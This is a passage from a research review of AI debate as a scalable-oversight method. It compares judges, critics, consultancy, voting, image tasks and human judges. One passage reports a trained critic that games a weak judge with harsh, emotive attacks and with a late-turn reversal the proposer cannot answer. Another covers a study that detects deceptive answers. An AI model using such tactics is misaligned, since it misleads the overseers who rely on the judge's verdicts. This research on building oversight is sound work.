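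Another commenter wanted to see judges check the debaters' premises and sources. The commenter argued that a correct verdict is poor evidence that debate works if the debater on the right side won with invalid claims and the judge didn't notice. The experimenters scored the MMLU-Pro judges' verdicts only for accuracy, so it is impossible to tell from the scores whether the judges checked anything.

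### What judges could train on

The idea of training the judge is older than the MMLU-Pro experiment. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023), the source of that experiment's blind baseline, describes a plan to train a judge extensively with a fixed population of debaters, on questions whose answers the experimenters know. It reports promising results, but they come from QuALITY, where the debaters could quote a story the judge couldn't see.

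Most later work has not trained the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) kept their judge fixed to test whether debate could make the signal from a weak but trusted judge more accurate. They describe an experiment by Lang, Huang and Li (2025) that did fine-tune a weak supervisor on material from strong debaters, as part of research on how weak models can train stronger ones. Elasky and colleagues changed only the judge's prompt. The main evidence that training helps a judge on closed questions is therefore still the 2024 post, whose judges are now several generations old.

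Training a judge also requires questions with known answers, but debate is meant to supervise answers that nobody can check, so a developer would have to hope that the judge does equally well on harder questions. It might if it had learned to weigh arguments. If it had instead learned to recognise a particular debater's hesitations, it could fail as soon as the developer trained that debater to sound confident. To find out which it had learned, experimenters could train a judge on one model's debates about easier questions, then test it on another model's debates about harder ones.

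## How much better than the judge the debaters must be

Training the judge or using better debaters can get more out of a debate on a closed question. No experiment gives a single figure for how much better than the judge the debaters must be. A general lead in ability seems to matter less than whether the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### A model that debates itself

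Khan and colleagues tested debate with no gap between debaters and judge before they chose to use stories hidden from the judge. GPT-4 argued for both answers and another copy of GPT-4 judged, on ten public benchmarks that included MMLU and TruthfulQA. They compared the results with GPT-4's best score when it answered alone, using four kinds of prompt: no examples, five worked examples, step-by-step reasoning, and making a plan before solving. Debate scored lower on nine of the ten benchmarks and higher on TruthfulQA.

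The baseline is demanding, because choosing the best of four scores afterwards slightly inflates the single model's result. A small deficit on one benchmark would therefore mean little, but luck is unlikely to explain nine deficits. The exception may be due to luck or to the questions, since a model that repeats a popular misconception when asked directly might still know the correct answer and state it when told to defend it.

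GPT-4 already scored above 70% without examples on all of these benchmarks, so Khan and colleagues suspected that debate could help more on harder questions. But on GPQA, where GPT-4 scored below 40%, the debaters didn't know enough to argue well.

They also tested a real capability gap, with GPT-4 debating and the weaker Claude 2 judging. Claude 2 did no better on MMLU with the debates than without them. They guessed that Claude 2 could not deliberate well enough to use what it read, and recommended trying again with the next generation of models.

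### Equal models that discuss and vote

In another line of research, several models, usually copies of one, answer a question with no judge and no assigned sides. They read each other's answers and may then change their own. After a few rounds, the most common answer becomes the final one. Researchers call this "multi-agent debate", though "discussion" is a better word. When the models are copies with the same inputs, this is a fairly direct test of whether equals can learn from each other by talking.

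The obvious comparison is a vote without discussion. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reports that voting and discussion among copies of ChatGPT both improved greatly on a single answer to reasoning problems. Discussion among three agents did slightly better than a vote among three answers, but each agent in a discussion answers several times. Voting did significantly better than discussion when both used the same total number of answers.

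*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) made the comparison on seven benchmarks with groups of five agents. The figures below are for discussions in which every agent sees all the others' answers.

| Model and task | One agent | Discussion, two rounds | Discussion, five rounds | Vote only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of seven | 72.1% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, average of seven | 62.0% | 69.3% | 67.6% | 72.4% |
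| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU medicine | 78.7% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, MMLU medicine | 74.4% | 78.7% | 74.6% | 82.0% |

The averages make voting look better than it was outside mathematics. Qwen's advantage from voting comes from the two mathematics tasks, mainly simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of discussion scored 76%. On the other five tasks, discussion was about one point ahead of voting for Qwen and about one point behind for Llama.

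Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose the urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so the agent answers correctly 60% of the time. The agent then sees five answers, its own and four from its peers, and adds a ball for each. If all five agents are equally good, three of those answers are right on average. The urn then holds an average of nine balls for the right answer out of 15, which is still 60%.

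In general, if the urn has *S* balls, a share *p* of them right, and the agent sees *N* answers that are each right with probability *p*, the expected new share is

(*Sp* + *Np*) / (*S* + *N*) = *p*

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. One discussion may move towards the truth and another away from it, but the average agent gets no better. The agents' average accuracy was indeed roughly flat from round to round. Voting helps for a separate reason. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 68% of the time.

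The theorem assumes much of what a defender of debate would dispute, though. An agent in this model adds one ball per answer no matter how good the reasoning behind it was, so the setup rules out any effect of arguments. The theorem shows that debate does not improve accuracy when equally able agents only count each other's answers. The flat accuracies suggest that these fairly small models did something close to that, but a model that is better at judging arguments would not have to.

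It also matters that the agents are equals. If the four peers were right 80% of the time, the same agent would see 3.8 right answers on average, and its share would rise from 60% to about 65%. A weak agent can therefore learn from stronger ones by counting answers. Counting doesn't help a judge in a debate with assigned sides, because one debater defends each answer. Adding one ball of each colour would change the judge's share from six out of ten to seven out of 12, or 58%, making it slightly less sure of the right answer.

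Choi and colleagues tried to steer discussions towards correct answers. When they used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning a correct answer, Qwen's accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. Nobody has the key in practice, so they also tried having agents keep an answer that matched the previous round's majority, or copy the majority 30% of the time. Over two rounds, each rule raised Qwen's average accuracy from about 73% to 76%, which was no higher than a plain vote achieved.

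Training could help agents respond to reasons. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) extends the analysis to agents that have learned to use criticism, and finds that they improve from round to round. But even with a lasting advantage, their improvement grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The agents also become more alike as they read the same messages, so voting adds less. This would explain why discussions often peak early and then get worse.

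A newer reasoning model changed its answers less often but still lost some correct ones. In one test in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a single agent running Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on scored 85.0%, and a group that discussed the questions scored 90.0% using 14.6 times as many tokens. The share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly fell from 93.0% to 91.0% during the discussion, but rose to 94.0% when the agents revised their answers alone.

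### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues (2026) had stronger models argue before weaker judges that could see everything the models saw. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a problem. Another copy, the critic, read it and agreed or disagreed. Both then argued their positions over two rounds, writing simultaneously, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

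Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. For each class of solution, correct and incorrect, precision *P* is the share of the judge's verdicts for that class that are true, and recall *R* is the share of solutions in the class that the judge finds. The two combine into

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 for correct solutions and F1 for incorrect ones. If 60.8% of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves every solution by always agreeing with the proposer has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 37.8%, because it finds none of the incorrect ones.

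| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
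| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

Where debate helped, it was mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. The share they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. In the programming tests, judges did not do as well when a second consultant replaced the critic, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

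The table also shows that the size of the debaters' lead over the judge does not by itself determine whether debate helps. On code, debate brought a large gain when the debaters led by 8.5 points in solving problems, but no gain when they led by 8.7 or 13.2 points.

### Usable advantage

The critic's ability to classify solutions separated the successes from the failures. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better at this than the judge was when the judge saw only the problem and the solution. In the other two, the critic led by only 0.7 points (the weaker Qwen pairing) or trailed slightly (gpt-oss). Whether a critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them did not predict which pairings succeeded, because this was true of every model.

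Elasky and colleagues add a second requirement, that the judge treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. They call the combination a usable advantage. To measure checking, they reviewed judges' written verdicts for signs such as whether the judge itself had worked through the problem. The figures are for correct verdicts.

| Judge | With a consultant | With full debate | With the critic's opening only |
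|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | 25% |

The three judges that gained checked in 78% to 100% of cases across all formats, including one where the judge saw only the solution. When a critic was present, the other two checked in only 16% to 53% of cases, less often than without one. They tended to summarise who had said what and then decide.

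In the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict on 94% to 99% of problems whether they saw only the critic's independent opening critique or the full debate. Elasky and colleagues add that a rebuttal could still be useful during training even if it changes no verdict.

In three of the five pairings behind these findings, the critic was better than the judge and the judge was attentive. In the other two, neither was true, so the data cannot show that both are needed. The judge and debaters in each pairing also came from the same model family. A commenter on the post pointed out that such models may understand each other's arguments unusually well, or miss the same errors.

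### Without the consultant

Consultancy is a weak baseline even when the consultant chooses its own answer, because a one-sided defence can make a judge more gullible. The closest equivalent to direct answering in these experiments is a judge that sees the problem and the solution but no speeches. In June 2026 Elasky and colleagues published these scores for all pairings, along with new results on olympiad-style mathematics. The debate and consultancy scores below include rebuttals.

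| Debater and judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | Puzzles | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Opus 4.6, 4.5 | Puzzles | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | Mathematics | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, 20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B, 20B | Mathematics | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
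| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

Debate beat consultancy significantly in five of the eight rows. The gain for gpt-oss in mathematics disappears when debate is compared with the judge that saw only the solution, because the consultant had lowered the judge's score by almost seven points. In the same comparison, the gain for the stronger Qwen pairing in mathematics shrinks from 15.5 points to 4.9, while the three large gains on puzzles and code remain, at 15 to 19 points. Debate can therefore clearly beat an unaided judge when nothing is hidden, at least on problems where an objection includes something to test.

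Some of this depends on the measure. A researcher who worked on earlier debate experiments objected in a comment that macro-F1 favours judges that split their verdicts evenly. When half the solutions are right, a judge that guesses at random scores 50% if it says "correct" half the time, but about 40% if it says "correct" nine times out of ten.

In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated what random judges with the same habits would have scored on code with the stronger Qwen pairing. Those judges' scores differed by only about one point between debate and consultancy. They also reported plain accuracy, where debate beat consultancy by about 11 points in both puzzle pairings, 7.6 on code, and 2.5 and 5.0 in the two successful mathematics pairings. So debate's advantage is real, but it looks larger in macro-F1 than in accuracy.

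The same commenter objected that if the critic is free to agree, the format is a "scaffolded grader" and not an adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accept that it is collaborative. The difference matters for closed questions, because the judge learns a stronger model's answer from the side the critic chooses.

### Copying a better critic

A judge could gain from that belief without checking anything. Let *j* be the judge's accuracy when it sees only the solution, and *c* the critic's accuracy. On some problems only the critic is right, and on others only the judge is. The first share minus the second is always *c* − *j*. Suppose the judge gives way to the critic in a share *u* of the cases where only the critic is right, and a share *v* of those where only the judge is. A judge that can't tell good objections from bad ones has *u* = *v*, and its accuracy changes by

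*u*(*c* − *j*)

Copying therefore helps whenever the critic is more accurate than the judge, but never by more than the difference in their accuracy. A judge that really checks accepts good corrections more often than bad ones (*u* > *v*), so it can gain accuracy even from a critic no better than itself. If the critic alone is right on 15% of problems and the judge alone is right on another 15%, a judge that accepts 60% of the good corrections and 30% of the bad ones gains 9 percentage points and loses 4.5, for a net gain of 4.5.

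The five original results could be explained about as well by the judge copying the critic as by the judge checking the critic's claims. A judge that copied would improve in the three pairings where the critic had a lead over it, but not in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 after reading the critic was within three points of the critic's own. In their June update, Elasky and colleagues write that judges are probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, although the prompt told them to verify.

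They support this with the judges' recall when the critic was right and when it was wrong.

| Judge | Recall when the critic was right | Recall when the critic was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 87.5% | 46.6% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 90.3% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.5% | 52.2% |

Problems that fool a critic are probably hard for the judge too, so part of each drop must come from the problems themselves. But Qwen3.5-35B's recall fell by 41 points even though it checked in 97% to 99% of its correct verdicts on code. The review covered only correct verdicts, so it could not show how carefully the judge checks when a mistaken critic misleads it.

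When debaters are assigned sides, the judge has no belief to copy, so any benefit must come from the arguments. This may partly explain why the 2024 comparison found so little benefit on closed questions while the 2026 experiments found large gains. Their tasks also differ, so nobody can yet say how much each difference contributes.

### A window for the judge

Together these results suggest that a judge must be weak enough, relative to the debaters, to need their help, but able enough to use it. GPT-4 judging itself was too strong relative to its debaters, as were Gemini 1.5 Pro in the 2024 comparison and gpt-oss-20B on code, whose critic classified solutions no better than it did. Claude 2 may have been too weak to judge GPT-4's debates. Qwen3-4B may have failed both conditions, because its critic was hardly stronger than the judge, and the judge made elementary arithmetic mistakes when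 it did check.

The window depends on the task as well as the models, so general rankings of models, such as those Carro and colleagues used, are a poor guide to it. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the critic and the judge on the intended kind of problem before using debate to grade answers.

Fine-tuning the judge can move the lower edge. The judges fine-tuned on MMLU-Pro debates benefited from GPT-4o's arguments, although prompting alone had not helped them. The upper edge is harder to move on closed questions, because the debaters have to know things the judge does not, and they usually cannot prove them.

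### Training the debaters

None of these debaters had been trained to win debates. Khan and colleagues tried fine-tuning GPT-3.5 for it and got unconvincing debates, and the early success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* relied on hiding a story from the judge. Two experiments from 2026 trained debaters on mathematics with nothing hidden. One of them, *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (Wells and colleagues, 2026), trained Qwen3-30B as proposer and critic. With the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge, debate training produced more accurate solutions than consultancy training. With Qwen3-30B itself as judge, there was no clear difference between the methods, probably because that judge classified solutions almost perfectly from the start. These results come from a single random seed, and the team had put more work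 into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts.

In the other experiment, the model that Kenton and colleagues trained started slightly below the judge and overtook it during training. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the test problems. The two-point gain in peak accuracy comes from comparing three runs without a critic to four with one, and Kenton and colleagues warn that their statistics overstate the certainty because several attempts at the same problem are not independent. In preliminary trials, critics that did not train alongside the solver did not help. By contrast, Gould and colleagues, in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), found little benefit in optimising the critic as well as the proposer, perhaps because they selected among samples instead of training.

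The judge stays fixed while the debaters improve, so the gap between them can move outside the range where debate works during training. The Llama judge in the Wells experiment increasingly rejected correct solutions as the critic learned to attack everything in harsh, emotive language. In the longer version of the game, the critic learned to call a solution correct at first and then denounce it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The proposer's solutions still kept improving.

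## Questions with images

Kenton and colleagues' 2024 comparison included one image task, with 128 questions from MMMU. The judge and both debaters saw the question, the image and two written answer options, and the debates otherwise ran as they did on closed questions. Kenton and colleagues report no significant difference between debate and direct answering (p = 0.11), and worse results with consultancy.

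### One model as judge and debater

The main weakness of the result is that Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only model in the study that could read images, was both debaters and the judge. Debate may have failed to help because the debaters had no hidden evidence to show the judge, or because they were no better than the judge at reading images or at college-level subjects. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, though testing a weaker judge on the same images would have helped.

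The model's own answer was right on 71% of the image questions, compared with 84% of the closed questions, so a lack of mistakes to correct doesn't explain the result. To break even, debate had to correct a share of the wrong verdicts about 2.4 times as large as the share of right verdicts it overturned (0.71 / 0.29), which is less than half the ratio needed on the closed questions. But a model would also score 71% on two-option questions if it knew the answers to 42% and guessed the rest, and the debaters would mostly be guessing on the same questions as the judge.

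The sample is also small. Suppose debate had changed the judge's verdict on 25 of the 128 questions, 17 in one direction and eight in the other. Accuracy would differ by seven percentage points, but the p-value would be about 0.11. The result is therefore compatible with a fairly large benefit or loss.

Even the finding about consultancy is less firm than it looks. The main text calls consultancy significantly worse than the other methods, but according to an appendix, the p-value for debate against consultancy was low on the other two groups of tasks and not on the image questions. The appendix also points out that the image group contains only one task.

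Kenton and colleagues drew their questions from 2,035 MMMU questions that come with a written explanation of the answer, so that a later experiment could show the explanation only to the debaters, as they had done with GPQA. Such an experiment would test the effect of hidden evidence while everyone still saw the image, but testing a weaker judge would also require a second vision model.

### A few pixels of a digit

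Debate has much clearer effects when the judge sees only part of the image. In the 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues, the debaters saw a handwritten digit and the judge saw nothing at first. One debater named the right digit and the other named a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels. The judge, a small image classifier trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels, picked whichever of the two named digits it rated more likely.

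| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar must keep its claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column gives the results for debate as intended. For each image, Irving and colleagues played the game against all nine possible lies and counted a win for the honest debater only if it beat every one. In the version that is easier for the liar, the liar won whenever the judge's best guess among all ten digits was wrong. With four pixels, forcing the liar to commit to one lie raised the honest debater's win rate by about 25 points, because a lie that can change during the game is harder to refute.

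The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent any, so a pixel works like a verified quotation from a story. The debaters also probably played far better than prompted language models do, because they were search programs that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge at every step.

Most of the remaining errors involved the digits 8 and 9. For instance, a dishonest debater could easily pass off a 5 as an 8. The rules allowed debaters to reveal only pixels with ink on them, so the honest debater could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line.

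The comparison with random pixels doesn't show whether the judge needed an opponent or only better pixels. A later post, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, also tests a consultant in a similar game, where the judge sees four of 36 square cells. When the judge had trained only on random cells, stronger consultants chose the right class less often, while debate's accuracy stayed steady. But debate did at most 2.9% better than a consultant that selected cells at random. Using that consultant was roughly equivalent to averaging the judge's opinion over many random views.

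When the experimenters trained the judge on the game itself, debate was about as effective as consultancy. On handwritten digits, a trained judge that saw only a consultant's four cells was right 95.8% of the time, compared with 92.3% in the best version of debate. The post's results suggest that much of the 2018 gain came from showing the judge well-chosen pixels, which one honest or well-disciplined agent could also do. The post does not rule out a fundamental advantage for debate in other settings.

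Irving and colleagues also built a version for people. Two players argue about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, and the judge sees only the rectangles they draw and at most one pixel from each. Alice might say that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to defend "dog", might call it a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice can reveal.

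One pixel is enough because the opponent can use it to expose a false claim about a colour immediately. If the opponent doesn't, the judge can take the claim as true. In informal games, lying was extremely difficult for players who knew how to play, but Irving and colleagues left a formal experiment to future work.

### Judges that cannot see the image

In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) hid the whole image from the judge. They used four vision models with about 7 billion parameters each and questions from MMMU, MathVista (mathematics with pictures) and MME (yes-or-no questions about images). When two models gave different answers, each defended its own for two rounds. This avoids making a model argue for an answer it would not choose, but limits the experiment to questions on which the models disagree.

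The judge was a text-only model that received the question, both answers, each debater's description of the image, and the debate. It scored each debater's premises for relevance, plausibility and detail, and checked them against that debater's description. It could also reject both answers on multiple-choice questions. Consultancy used the same questions, but a single model defended its answer while the judge questioned it.

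| Debater or consultant | Its own accuracy | Judge with consultancy | Judge with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

The 29-point gain for Molmo-O is a poor measure of what debate adds. Molmo-O debated against models that were usually better than it was, so a judge could have improved on Molmo-O's score just by siding with the opponent. The gain over the strongest debater, Qwen2.5-VL, is 5.5 points, and consultancy produced most of that gain too. When one model was much better than the other, as Qwen2.5-VL was compared with Molmo-O on MME, both debate and consultancy made the answers worse.

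The judge was weaker than the debaters because it couldn't see the images, but it was a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters and was probably better at reasoning in text. This may explain how it reached 46.5% accuracy with Molmo-O as a consultant, although Molmo-O was right only 30.7% of the time and was its only source of information about the image.

Adhikari and Lapata don't report how accurately the judge answers from the question alone. Some image questions can be answered from their wording, so the judge may have gotten some answers right without the debaters' help. Without that baseline, readers can't tell how much debate improved on direct answering, the comparison Kenton and colleagues made.

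The experiment gives some evidence that an opponent makes a blind judge less gullible. In debate, the models won roughly as often as they were right, whereas three of the four consultants persuaded the judge considerably more often than they were right. Training on the judge's explanations from the debates also helped LLaVA-1.5, a weaker model that had not debated. Its average accuracy on sets of questions it had not trained on rose from 45.3% to 52.1%. Training on explanations from the consultancy sessions instead lowered it to 43.4%.

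The judge had nothing like a verified quotation or a revealed pixel to check claims against. It could notice when a debater contradicted itself, but a debater could still mislead it by consistently describing an object that wasn't in the image. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge this and suggest giving the judge partial access to the image.

### What a shared image leaves to argue about

Suppose an invented question shows an X-ray of a wrist and asks which of two bones is broken. When the judge has the X-ray too, the debaters can still help it in several ways:

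- They can point to a region. One debater might mention a faint dark line across a bone on the thumb side, which the judge had overlooked.
- They can correct a misreading. The other might reply that the line is only the edge of a neighbouring bone.
- They can supply subject knowledge, for example that the bone on the thumb side is the scaphoid.

The judge can check the claim about the line by looking again. It may also be able to settle the objection by following the line to see whether it continues past the bone, though this takes better eyesight and perhaps some experience with X-rays. It can't learn the name of the bone from the image. If the debaters disagree about the name, the judge is in the same position as on a closed question about a fact it doesn't know.

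Pointing to part of an image adds no new information, but it can save the judge work, just as giving the factors of a large number saves the work of finding them. Many MMMU questions require both perception and college-level knowledge, so a debate could correct the judge's misreading of the image and still not give the judge a reason to accept the right answer.

A judge and debaters that are copies of the same model are also likely to misread the same things. Gemini 1.5 Pro may sometimes have noticed as a debater what it missed as a judge, as it did on logic puzzles. But if it could not read a faint label at all, neither debater could tell the judge what the label said.

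### Whether model judges can check by looking

A judge that sees an image may not be able to use it to check a claim. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested this on nine judges in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*. They took a correct written solution to an image question and made a copy with one false claim about the image, such as a wrong value read from a chart. Each judge saw the image and scored both versions, and it passed if it scored the correct one higher.

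| Judge | Average pass rate over four sets of questions |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% |
| VisualPRM-8B, trained to assess reasoning | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87% |

A judge that ignored the image should pass at most half the time, and less often if it gives many equal scores, because ties count as failures. The two lowest scores therefore do not prove that those judges saw nothing. The averages are also rough because two of the four sets have only 16 and 22 questions.

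Even so, the range is wide enough to matter for debate. If one debater says that a bar in a chart reaches 40 and the other says 50, Gemini 3.5 Flash could often settle the dispute by looking at the chart, while several of the other judges would often fail. A judge that cannot settle it has to decide by how convincing each debater sounds, so part of a shared image may in practice be hidden from that judge. Khanbayov and Kurban cite earlier findings that model judges favour the more informative of two answers even when it contradicts the image, and that supplying the image raised judges' accuracy by less than 5% on one benchmark.

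Debate could therefore help, because a debater that perceives images better than the judge could point out a detail the judge would otherwise miss. It could also do harm, because a judge that relies on text more than on the image may believe a fluent description of something that isn't there. The MMMU result cannot show which effect is stronger when the debaters see better than the judge.

### Tests with a weaker judge

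As of October 2026, apparently no one has published a test in which stronger models debate questions about photographs or diagrams before a weaker judge that sees the same images. Most of the recent work on debate with images has a different purpose.

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compares ways for several models to answer questions together, on six image datasets and seven text datasets. Its main comparison tested every method on the same underlying models. Groups of different models did no better in most cases. Methods in which the models cooperated did better than one in which a model had to play devil's advocate, and the gap was larger on image questions. The model that combined the answers often failed to recognise valid reasoning in the discussion. This fits the evidence from text that a correct argument doesn't help if nobody acts on it, but the paper doesn't measure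 what a weaker judge would gain.

Cherian, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *WISE*, had some models solve image problems and others check and weight the solutions. They report accuracy 2–7% higher than earlier multi-agent debate methods. Their aim was also to get better answers from a group, and their comparison with other kinds of group discussion doesn't show whether a judge needed a discussion at all.

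*Debate with Images*, by Fang, Hou and colleagues, comes closer to helping a judge look at the image. Its debaters argue about whether an AI system's answer to a user was deceptive. They can zoom in on the image, draw boxes and lines, or estimate distances, and the judge sees the results as well as the original image. In one case, a system calls a kitchen very spacious even though it had reasoned that a wide-angle lens hides the true size. A debater can mark distances on the photograph to support its objection.

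With GPT-4o, this method was 1.25 times as accurate as a single judge, which scored 61.5%. That would put debate at about 77%. The result suggests that pointing at evidence can help even when the judge already has the image. But Fang and colleagues designed the method to detect deception, which also depends on comparing the system's answer with its reasoning. They did not set out to test whether a weak judge can supervise stronger debaters.

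The closest test with a weaker judge is the experiment by Elasky and colleagues on ARC-AGI-2, where debate clearly beat both consultancy and a judge that saw only the proposed solution. Those puzzles are visual, but their grids have a small number of coloured cells, which a program can write out exactly as numbers. A judge can check a cell against a proposed rule without deciding whether a shadow is a fracture or what a blurred label says. The judge could also gain by copying the critic.

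## Human judges and the same question

Nearly all the judges in the shared-input experiments so far were models. The exceptions were the 2022 crowdworkers, who could open the story and gained nothing from the arguments. People could still be better judges than models. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models judge debates poorly because developers tune them to answer questions directly, which is not a problem for people. A person also usually knows far less than a leading model about a specialised subject, so the debaters can tell a person more that is new.

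### Debates about little-known technology

Carro and colleagues ran the most direct test. They recruited about 690 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, and kept 507 after removing those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. These people were spread over five experiments, and the main debate result comes from 92 participants.

Each participant first chose between two general statements, such as that people have or have not achieved controlled nuclear fusion on Earth. They then chose between two more specific statements, such as that the Joint European Torus, a fusion reactor, produced a record 59 megajoules of fusion energy or that it never generated any plasma. They gave their confidence in the second choice from 0 to 100, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered the same question again. Participants were not allowed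 to look anything up. The debaters had no source text either, so they could offer only arguments and facts from memory.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The published percentages imply that 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four switched the other way. The p-value is .028 after correction for the number of tests.

In the consultancy experiment, 80 people questioned a single Claude Opus 4.5 that defended an assigned statement. Their accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, with 16 corrections and 18 new mistakes. Their average confidence nevertheless rose from 57 to 73. Confidence rose less after debate, from 58 to 68.

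The two groups' final scores, 57.6% and 48.75%, are closer than these changes suggest. They differ by 8.9 points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +24. The case that debate beat consultancy therefore depends on the debate group having started ten points lower.

### How much of the gain is recovery

A group that scores 41.3% on two-option questions is doing worse than guessing, so part of the 16-point gain could be a return to 50%. The design gives some reason to suspect this, because Carro and colleagues wanted roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs, and they randomly removed some responses from any side that was too large. Someone who thinks that fusion has never worked will tend to believe that the reactor failed, so including many such people lowers starting accuracy.

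Balancing should bring starting accuracy to about 50%, but it was 41% in the main experiment. In each of the other four human experiments, it was between 50% and 52%. People in those four experiments chose the right specific statement 66% of the time when their general belief was true and 33% of the time when it was false. The 92 people in the main experiment were unusual mostly because the 45 with a false belief got only nine questions right, or 20%, which could be bad luck.

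Two of the other experiments show the effect of debate from a more typical starting point. Participants read a debate and gave a second verdict alone, before discussing it with other people or with two models.

| What people read | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before a discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
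| Debate, before a discussion with models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

Taken together, the two groups that started near 50% rose from 51.3% to 59.1%. This gain of 7.8 points is about half the headline figure. Their 39 corrections and 21 new mistakes give a p-value of about 0.03 before any correction for multiple tests. (Carro and colleagues tested the groups separately, with a correction, and neither gain was significant.)

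Eight points therefore seems a better guess than 16 for how much these debates help people who start near 50%. The guess is still rough, because the two groups gained 11 and 4 points after much the same procedure. Also, no group answered twice without reading anything in between, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the question.

People with a false general belief accounted for 11 of the 15 net corrections in the main experiment. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, but their final accuracy did not exceed 50% in any of the debate groups.

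Another experiment tested whether people learned about the subject or only which speaker to side with, but the evidence was weak. The 89 participants read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a related claim. For example, after a debate about American policy on supersonic flights, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Participants answered correctly 58.4% of the time, close to the result of the main experiment but not significantly better than guessing.

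More confident people were somewhat more likely to be right. Among those who had read a debate, keeping only verdicts with confidence of at least 75 raised accuracy from 61% to 74%. Combining verdicts may also help. When Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into artificial groups of three, the majority verdict was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Actual discussion did not measurably improve accuracy.

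### People and models under the break-even rule

Carro and colleagues' title contrasts people, who correct their judgments through debate, with weaker models, which do not. But the people's accuracy before the debate was near or below 50%, while the five large models started at about 85% or higher when the experimenters had not planted a belief in their instructions. By the break-even rule, the share of wrong verdicts corrected, divided by the share of right verdicts overturned, has to be about eight times as high for a judge that starts at 85% as for one that starts at 41%.

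The numbers of changed verdicts allow a direct comparison.

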